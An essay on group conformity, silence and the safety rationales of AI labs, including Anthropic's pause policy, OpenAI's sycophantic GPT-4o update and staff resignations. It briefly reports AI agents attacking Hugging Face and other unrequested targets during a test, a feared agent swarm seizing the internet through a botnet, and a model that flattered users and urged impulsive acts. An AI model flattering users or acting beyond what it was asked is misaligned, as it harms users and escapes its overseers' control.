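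In experiments, people follow others less readily than the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments and found that the average player goes against her own evidence only when the odds that it is wrong are better than 2 to 1. The third reviewer, whose evidence has odds of 5 to 4 of being wrong, would stick to her own view. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on that paper, dispute his estimates. If Weizsäcker is right, this stubbornness costs individuals money but helps the group. If every reviewer followed the 2-to-1 rule and everyone knew it, a cascade would start only when one decision had three more votes than the other, and only one cascade in nine would be wrong.

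Professionals seem less likely than students to follow other people's judgements over their own, though they sometimes do. In *Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006), 55 market professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade and 54 students guessed which of two urns a ball they had drawn came from, after hearing earlier players' guesses. When the odds favoured going against their own draw, students did so in 61 per cent of decisions and professionals in 49 per cent. The professionals also joined significantly fewer wrong cascades. The task had little to do with trading, so the difference may come from experience of judging how much weight to give other people's choices, which AI researchers may or may not have.

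The bigger difference between the model and a lab is that colleagues can talk. If the third reviewer can read the first two reviewers' notes, she can use their evidence instead of guessing at it from their decisions. So cascades are most likely where people pass on a conclusion without their reasons, such as when a reviewer receives a release form that already has five signatures.

### One person against a room

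In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested what people would say when everyone else in the room was plainly wrong. Each subject sat with six to eight people who posed as volunteers but worked for Asch, and had to say which of three lines was as long as a reference line. On certain trials the others all gave the same wrong answer aloud, and the subject answered next to last. The 123 subjects gave a wrong answer on 36.8 per cent of those trials.

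Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 subjects, most of them young, and five confederates in each group. Subjects almost never made mistakes when the group was right, but did so 33 per cent of the time when it was wrong, ranging from 10 per cent on one trial to 47 per cent on another. A 1996 meta-analysis of 44 close replications found a somewhat lower average of 25 per cent. In all of these experiments, most answers were still correct.

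In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch also reported that subjects went along with the majority only about a quarter as often in a version of the experiment where one other person gave the right answer. Whether anyone agrees with the tester may therefore matter more than how many colleagues disagree with her.

Paying people for correct answers also helps, but less. Franzen and Mader gave all their subjects 20 Swiss francs and paid about half of them another franc for each correct answer. The error rate was 25 per cent with the reward and 33 per cent without it. The reward was tiny, so we can't tell whether a large one would have removed the effect. Earlier studies disagree about whether rewards reduce conformity. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues in which people had to identify someone they had seen. A chance to win $20 cut conformity by about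 half when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, because someone who badly wants to get a hard question right has good reason to think that the others may know better.

Most safety judgements are closer to the hard task. Nobody in Asch's room needed help to see which line was longer, but the tester might be wrong about what a hidden mistake means. If she gives way to five colleagues, she may be conforming or learning from them, and her behaviour would look the same either way. The evidence on unclear questions is also weaker. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, note that one replication with a more ambiguous task than Asch's had mixed results.

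Franzen and Mader also asked the same subjects five political questions, each after the confederates had all said yes or all said no. When the confederates said yes to more power for trade unions, 72 per cent of subjects said yes too, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader consider close to the result for the line judgements. But the gap combines a push towards yes in some groups with a push towards no in others, and no subjects answered these questions without pressure. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved about 19 per cent of subjects, well below the 33 per cent who gave way on the lines.

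Laboratory results could understate or overstate what happens among colleagues. The subjects in Bern were strangers who would never have to work together. According to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina found more conformity when the majority belonged to the subject's own group, which suggests that colleagues have more influence than strangers. But colleagues can also ask each other for reasons, and it is a researcher's job to find faults. In Mallinson and Hatemi's own experiment, 38 per cent of participants changed their minds about a local political issue after a face-to-face discussion, compared with 8 per cent of those who only read opposing information. The experiment had 58 participants, and the discussion included real arguments, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from social pressure.

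We also can't assume that clever people are better at resisting group pressure. Franzen and Mader gave their subjects a short intelligence test and found no significant link between scores and conformity. They found no clear effect of self-esteem either.

In Asch's experiment and in Bern, the confederates gave their answers without any reasons, so people can conform without a shared story. At work, a story can also change what disagreement means. If the lab believes that careful people must stay ahead of careless ones, a researcher who wants to delay a release may seem to be helping the careless. The facts about the model are the same, but she now risks more by mentioning them. The story can also leave her without an ally, because a colleague with the same doubt has the same reason to keep quiet.

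### Mistaking silence for agreement

Participants in Asch's experiment heard the majority's answers, but in many meetings nobody says anything, and each person has to guess what the others think. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately doubt something but wrongly believe that most of the others accept it.

In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with the drinking habits on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, the students rated themselves less comfortable than the average student. That can't be true of the students as a whole, so many must have misjudged their peers. They made the same mistake about their own friends, which suggests that knowing people well doesn't prevent it. Over a semester, the men's attitudes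 moved towards the norm they had imagined, but the women's did not. If the same thing happened at a lab, some researchers who at first hid a worry would eventually stop having it.

How strongly a group's silence suggests that a model is safe depends on how often worried people speak up. Suppose each colleague has a 70 per cent chance of being privately worried if a model is unsafe, and a 10 per cent chance if it is safe. Nine colleagues sit through a release meeting and say nothing. If worried people always speak up, each colleague is three times as likely to stay silent when the model is safe as when it is unsafe, so the silence of all nine multiplies the odds of safety by 3⁹, or almost 20,000. If only one worried person in ten speaks up, the same silence less than doubles the odds.

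These numbers are invented, and real colleagues' worries are not independent, but the contrast shows how a flattering story can do harm. People at a lab may tell themselves that everyone there always says what they think. A quiet meeting is good evidence if that is true, but if it is false, everyone who believes it will be far too reassured by the quiet, including those who are keeping their own worries to themselves.

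Research on workplaces suggests that such silence is common. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, most of whom could recall feeling unable to raise a problem with their bosses. The reason they gave most often was fear of being labelled or seen in a bad light. This fits with Kroll and colleagues' finding that employees hide bad news when they have no solution to offer. Because the interviews were with real employees about real bosses, the study is more relevant to a lab than experiments with strangers. But it relied on what people remembered and were willing to admit, and it doesn't show how often their silence changed a decision.

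An employee could keep quiet because she fears losing her job, whatever story her colleagues believe. If she keeps quiet because she expects them to think she has missed the point of the company, she is responding to something closer to a shared story. Most people probably couldn't say which worried them more.

People sometimes stay silent even though they know what the others think, so not every silence is a case of pluralistic ignorance. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the Challenger call disagreed, Thiokol's engineers said nothing, but each of them knew what the others thought because they had spent the evening arguing. They may have felt that they had already lost. Marshall's managers had not heard what Boisjoly and Thompson said during the half-hour break, so they had only a signed recommendation and the engineers' silence to go on.

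## Which stories do AI labs use to justify safety decisions?

A shared story can affect a lab's decision before any testing starts. Four rationales recur in what AI labs publish: a careful lab that stops will hand the lead to a careless one; a careful lab at the frontier raises everyone else's standards; some of a model's faults appear only in use, so a lab should release its systems in steps; and AI will do so much good that delay is harmful too. Each has a serious argument behind it, but all of them rest on claims about the world that could be false.

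### How researchers have studied the labs' language

To study how companies talk about safety, De and colleagues searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "responsibility", and collected the top 25 results for each company. They finished by July 2025. Most of the documents were announcements or opinion pieces. Two researchers separately labelled samples by theme and compared their results, then one of them labelled the whole set.

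They found that the companies present safety as a process that nobody can finish before release. The companies also divide responsibility among themselves, users and governments, but leave unclear who would answer for actual harm. The companies ask for regulation but want it to be "surgical", in Anthropic's word, and they compare their own testing with that of nuclear plants and aircraft. The aircraft comparison fits poorly with finishing safety work after release, because a new airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it.

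This kind of close reading can't show how much weight the companies give to each theme. None of the study's seven search words targets documents about rivals, which may be why the race between labs isn't one of its main themes. The race is more prominent in Dahlgren's blog post *From the AI company storybook*, which lists five narratives. They include "we're the good guys" and the inevitability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in most fields. Dahlgren points out that a company that believes AGI is inevitable can justify moving fast so that nobody worse builds it first. But Dahlgren admits to exaggerating and cherry-picking quotations, so the list is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence.

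### "If we stop, someone less careful will lead"

Anthropic gave an unusually clear statement of the race rationale in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful developers would no longer be able to do safety research. Sometimes the feared rival is a state. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

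The argument is strongest when it concerns total risk. What matters to the public is the chance of a catastrophe from anyone's AI, so a pause that makes one lab safer could still make the world more dangerous. Suppose that a lab has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it carries on. If it pauses to improve its safeguards and keeps its lead, the chance falls to 5 per cent, but if a careless rival overtakes it, the chance rises to 20 per cent. Let q be the chance that the rival overtakes. Pausing is safer if

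20q + 5(1 − q) < 10

which is true when q is below one third. If the rival is as careful as the lab, so that its figure is also 10 per cent, pausing is safer for any q below 1.

The numbers are invented, but they show how much a lab needs to know before it can use this rationale. It needs some idea of how likely a rival is to overtake it, how much more dangerous that rival would be, and how much the pause would improve safety. It also has to be right that it is more careful than its rivals. Every lab can make the same argument about the others, but at most one can be the most careful.

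A lab can cite the race with its rivals to justify training its next model, releasing it sooner or refusing to promise a pause. This argument would look weaker if labs that paused kept their position, or if their rivals slowed down as well. When the rival is a state, the size of the lead also matters, since a six-week delay can't put a country that is a year behind in front.

### "A careful lab raises everyone's standards"

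Anthropic's founding story is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) says that the company set out to make AI less risky than it would have been without Anthropic. It would do this through what he calls a race to the top, in which other companies adopt its safety techniques and compete with it to look responsible. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

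Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first scaling policy in September 2023, and that governments in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. The timing is consistent with imitation, though the companies may have been responding to the same public pressure. Copying such a framework is also cheaper than putting in place the safeguards it describes.

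The race-to-the-top rationale justifies training models about as capable as anyone's, because rivals would ignore a lab that had fallen far behind. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over other companies' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify this if even the best safety standards are inadequate. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. So Anthropic can use this rationale to justify staying near the frontier, but it needs a further argument to justify being first.

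The rationale would be weaker if rivals copied Anthropic's capabilities but not its safeguards, or if they were as quick to follow Anthropic in loosening safeguards as in tightening them.

### "We learn by releasing in steps"

Companies usually describe iterative deployment as a way of learning. In one of the documents that De and colleagues collected, Anthropic promises to keep "learning from both successes and failures along the way". De and colleagues also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the US Congress in 2023 that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released so far "vastly outweigh the risks".

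Release does reveal faults that tests miss. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a lab that tries 10,000 conversations before release has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. A million conversations with users would almost certainly reveal it. It is also better to discover a type of fault in a weak model than in a strong one.

For this to work, the early harm has to be small and reversible, someone has to notice it, and the lab has to fix the problem before it releases a more capable model. Anthropic's experience casts doubt on whether labs can learn that quickly. It supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models add to biological risk, but says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A cautious release schedule also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during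 a test.

The rationale lets a lab release a model with known flaws and treat later incidents as lessons. This can make the rationale impossible to refute. If the lab takes a release without incidents as evidence that the model was safe, and a release with incidents as evidence that the company is learning, no result counts against releasing the next model. NASA's managers reasoned in a similar way when eroded O-rings came back from safe flights. A lab could avoid this problem by announcing, before release, what kind of incident would make it withdraw the model.

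### "Our mission is too important to delay"

De and colleagues quote OpenAI's claim that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first. Dahlgren quotes DeepMind's mission, which is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Amodei describes AI's benefits to humanity in more personal terms. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

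If he is right, people will die because of delay. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay would lead to about 500,000 more deaths. But about 8 billion people are alive, so a month's delay would prevent as many deaths on average as it caused if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by just 1 in 16,000. Anyone who takes that danger seriously can use the mission to justify waiting as easily as hurrying.

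The argument for hurrying also assumes that the benefits depend on this lab and will reach the people who need them. Because the mission is a goal and not a method, a lab can claim that almost any decision serves it. A better test is whether the lab ever gives anything up for its mission. Amodei says Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when it has to give something up, and sometimes doesn't.

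Both companies also say they would give up the technology in some circumstances. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. In these statements, neither company specifies what evidence would lead it to give up the technology.

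### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In May 2025 Anthropic still described its scaling policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Earlier versions had always allowed the company to revise its key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

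In its new policy, Anthropic does promise delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could bring about two years of AI progress in one year, measured against the average rate from 2018 to 2024.

| If Anthropic's safeguards fall short and… | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | don't train or release | delay while the lead lasts |
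| every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | don't train or release | delay until Anthropic matches them |
| a careless competitor is close | don't train or release | no promise to delay |

The bottom row is the situation the race rationale describes, and the only one of the three in which Anthropic no longer promises to wait.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had become hard to interpret. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. This left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It might also later need safeguards that no single company could provide. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest standard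 of security against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future requirements so they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

These reasons suggest that Anthropic might be unable to build the safeguards, but they don't explain why it should train the model anyway. A company that can't meet a safety requirement can still keep its promise by waiting. Anthropic rejects waiting because it believes that a lone pause could make the world less safe. That belief may be correct, but the policy gives no figures for the chance that a rival would overtake Anthropic or for how much worse the rival would be. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

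Anthropic's new policy makes it harder to cite the AI race as an automatic justification. If the risk from the whole industry is high, and the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. But Anthropic's own experts write the comparison, and the policy requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out a significant amount of information.

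GovAI thought honesty about constraints was better, on balance, than commitments a company won't keep. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

The published reasons don't show that any Anthropic researcher thought the new policy unsafe, so we can't call it an override. But the policy does change what a researcher would have to prove to object later. Under the old policy, a tester who thought the safeguards inadequate could argue that releasing the model would break a promise. Now she may have to show that a delay is worth the advantage it would give a rival, which is outside her expertise.

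### Weaker pledges at four companies

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for action on catastrophic AI risk, published its latest AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still came first, with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

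The grades depend heavily on the opinions of the reviewers, several of whom are prominent critics of the industry. Four of the companies didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about them. The finding about pause commitments is more reliable because anyone can compare a company's old promises with its new ones.

Standards on this point fell at four companies, including the one that had hoped to lead by example, which counts against the idea that a careful lab raises everyone's standards. The finding doesn't show whether the companies copied one another or competition pushed each of them separately. Whatever the cause, every weakened pledge makes the race rationale more persuasive to other labs, because they can cite their rivals' lower standards as a reason to lower their own.

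### How Amodei came to argue for slowing down

Earlier in the year, Mowshowitz criticised Amodei in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, describing him as committed to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. In September, less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little use for a slowdown, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much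 from them about alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wanted labs to spend the time on testing and on understanding how models work inside, among other things.

His plan has three parts: outside evaluators with employee-level access inside each lab, common limits among companies in democracies, and agreements with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Employees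 of frontier labs have also written an open letter on pacing.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both treated the race as a reason not to slow down, while Amodei was trying to find a way to slow down within it.

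By the end of November, Anthropic had taken further steps on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did not tell reporters of any incident that prompted the delay, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic acted "proactively". UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety and security work, but smaller-scale research continued.

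These steps may not slow progress much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He estimated that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that an announced delay can be much longer than the delay it causes in dangerous capabilities.

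On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, which calls for an agreement among labs rather than the legal limits Amodei wants. Reece (2026) writes in *Today's AI safety posts* that Amodei is concerned with how fast AI advances, and OpenAI with how much smarter than people it should become. OpenAI wants labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. It says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

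The pauses at both companies are evidence against the strongest version of the race rationale, in which a lab can't slow down alone without losing its competitive position. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in the same month it postponed its training run. But a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of what would happen in a pause of a year or more, when a company could lose its place at the frontier.

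Barkett and colleagues distinguish learning from drift by looking at what a change of policy follows. By that test, Amodei's change of mind in September looks like learning, because it came after a serious incident and evidence of faster progress. The change in February is harder to classify, because Anthropic cited its rivals and the political climate as well as the difficulty of interpreting its tests. The September change also has less flattering explanations. Alberto notes that two American companies dominated the frontier by then, which made slowing down less risky for them, and that some readers saw the essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock market launch.

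Amodei has kept much of the old story. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland also worries about losing to China, but he would pause as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. He would then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as he could without losing.

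## Have researchers' safety judgements been overridden at AI labs?

AI labs seldom publish what their researchers thought of a decision before it was made, though they do publish reasons for their policies. The best-documented exception is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in April 2025 and withdrew within days. Most of the other evidence comes from people who resigned. They tend to criticise a company's general direction, so it is hard to tell which decisions went against whose advice.

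### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, including for users' mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

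OpenAI thinks the fault came from training. During reinforcement learning, a set of reward signals rates the model's answers, and for this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. This signal and several other changes had each looked helpful on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

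Staff checked the model in several ways before launch. It generally did well on automated tests of its maths, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also with high-stakes questions such as those about suicide. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, in what staff called a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

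OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it, a decision OpenAI says was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

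OpenAI also says it didn't catch the problem before launch. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but some testers had noticed that something was wrong.

### Did the numbers overrule the testers?

In his blog post *2nd May 2025*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) said he thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests "overrule those vibe checks". If he is right, OpenAI's norm was to trust measured results and count a doubt only when someone could quantify it. Marshall's managers applied a similar standard when they asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern about the O-rings.

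OpenAI's account gives this reading some support. The company had asked its designers to talk to the model because they might notice problems the other tests missed, but it treated their impressions as too subjective to stop a launch. It had also used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating made-up things as fact) more to track progress than to block releases. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block launches on qualitative grounds even when A/B test results looked good, which suggests it had not been doing so before.

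But OpenAI's leaders may have weighed the evidence and found the A/B test results more convincing than the testers' comments. Whether that was reasonable depends on what the A/B test could detect. Suppose the comments gave the leaders reason to put the chance of a serious fault in the model's behaviour at 30 per cent. If a sound update does well in an A/B test 80 per cent of the time and a faulty one only 20 per cent of the time, a good result lowers the chance of a fault to about 10 per cent. But users like flattery, so an update that is faulty because it flatters them might do well 90 per cent of the time. In that case, the same good result raises the chance of a fault slightly, to about 33 per cent.

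These figures are invented, but they show why users' approval was a poor reason to overrule the testers. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to check it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so some of them could probably have pointed this out.

A norm of trusting measurements would explain why their knowledge didn't affect the decision, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy and didn't yet include the company's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The developers of the healthcare algorithm that Kroll and colleagues describe made a similar mistake by choosing a biased measure even though they worried about bias.

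Commercial pressure may also help explain why OpenAI launched the update, since people use a chatbot more if they like it, but it probably wasn't the only reason. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't plan to announce it, so delaying it by a week would have cost little.

It is also doubtful that the testers had formed a safety judgement. Some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and OpenAI doesn't say how many felt uneasy, whether any of them recommended a delay, or who made the decision. The norm probably affected the outcome, but it overrode a vague doubt, which might have become a safety judgement if someone had been given a week to look into it.

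OpenAI has an interest in blaming a missing test, which is easier to fix than a bad habit. But its account of the testers' doubts is more believable, because those doubts make the decision look worse and OpenAI could have blamed the missing test without mentioning them.

The episode also gives some support to releasing models in steps. Within days, OpenAI found a fault that its tests had missed, and it could restore the old model. But it couldn't undo anything people had already done on the new model's advice.

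### The Superalignment team's missing computing power

A year earlier, OpenAI had lost the leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on how to keep AI under control once it becomes much more capable than people. The company had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, but Fortune magazine later reported that the team never got it.

Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and resigned in May 2024, a couple of days after him. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024), and said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time. OpenAI dissolved the team after he left. In February 2026 it also disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo considers the earlier team's successor.

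A promise of 20 per cent is more specific than a complaint about culture, because the team either received that much or it didn't. But outsiders can't check the reported shortfall, because they can't see how OpenAI allocates its computers. Leike's explanation, which blamed products, is also one-sided. We would need to know how the people who allocated the computers understood their decisions.

If Leike is right, money could explain the decision without any shared story. A chip that runs a safety experiment can't serve a paying customer at the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, gave a different explanation. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* quotes him as saying that the company was "really excited" about building AGI and was recklessly racing to be first. That would be closer to a shared story, because people excited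 about AGI might neglect safety research even if they earned nothing from their products. Both explanations predict the same shortage of computing power, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

The commentary in TheWrap also argues that people were leaving because they worried that OpenAI, as it then operated, might overlook future dangers, not because of a secret, dangerous breakthrough. This is a judgement about how the company worked, and it could have been sound even if every model OpenAI had released so far was safe.

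The resignations may also have left OpenAI less able to recognise new dangers. Kokotajlo said they had decimated its AGI safety researchers, and Fortune (2024) named eight who had left, including John Schulman, a co-founder. A lab that loses such people could have fewer disputes about safety while making worse decisions.

### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out that he didn't specify why he was leaving.

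Fifteen days after Sharma resigned, Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect without the old pledge to pause. Sharma didn't connect the two events, and he may have left for other reasons. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) gives more of his letter, in which he describes pressure within the organisation to neglect what is most important. He says he has seen the same difficulty in himself and in society at large, so the letter describes a common human weakness. We can't identify a decision at Anthropic that went against his advice.

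Jacob Coxon was more direct when he left Anthropic in September. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and had previously worked at OpenAI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), he accused both labs of gambling with people's lives in the race to build more autonomous systems. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* reports that he also warned AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

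Neither lab had stopped building more powerful models. Fortune (2026) reported in the same week that OpenAI had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than any it had released. Fortune described both companies as struggling to balance safety research with the need to win customers before they sold shares to the public.

Coxon may disagree with Anthropic more about how much risk to accept than about how much there is. Amodei warned of severe danger a few days later and called on the industry to slow down. He and Coxon could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a lab should keep training its next model while its rivals train theirs.

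The race rationale probably matters a lot to that disagreement. But Amodei has argued for it at length in public and has revised part of his position, so he doesn't seem to use it as a slogan to end discussion. If Anthropic's leaders considered Coxon's view and rejected it because they thought pausing alone would be more dangerous, they didn't override his judgement in the sense used here.

### Robinson's case against OpenAI's culture

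David Robinson has made the clearest accusation that a shared way of thinking has made a lab unsafe. After resigning from OpenAI, he published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework.

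In a passage quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, Robinson calls his colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. He thinks they still fail to take enough care as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next". According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he believes the company's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

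This optimism underlies iterative deployment. In an interview published as WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson accepted that trying out many models had served OpenAI well when it made chatbots. But he said agents that act in the world need much more rigour and redundancy, meaning extra layers of protection that still work when one fails. For example, an airline mechanic ticking the wrong box after a bad night's sleep shouldn't be enough to cause a crash.

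To illustrate his worry with made-up numbers, if each major launch had a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 12 launches would be 46 per cent. A company could accept that risk if it could reverse every failure as quickly as OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update, but not if one of them might be permanent. Robinson cites a warning from Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If Christiano is right, Robinson argues, the industry can't count on a second attempt.

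OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The reply has some support, since OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model after internal tests just days before the essay appeared. But a policy of slowing down when necessary works only if someone recognises the need in time. Robinson argues that people who expect to solve every problem later will recognise that need too late.

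Such optimism could override a safety judgement by preventing it from forming, as with the tester who expects the next update to fix a fault. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports another explanation from Robinson, who says he could have stayed to fight for changes in culture and staffing, but that his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had very little time for them. People that busy might miss a danger whatever they believe about their ability to fix it.

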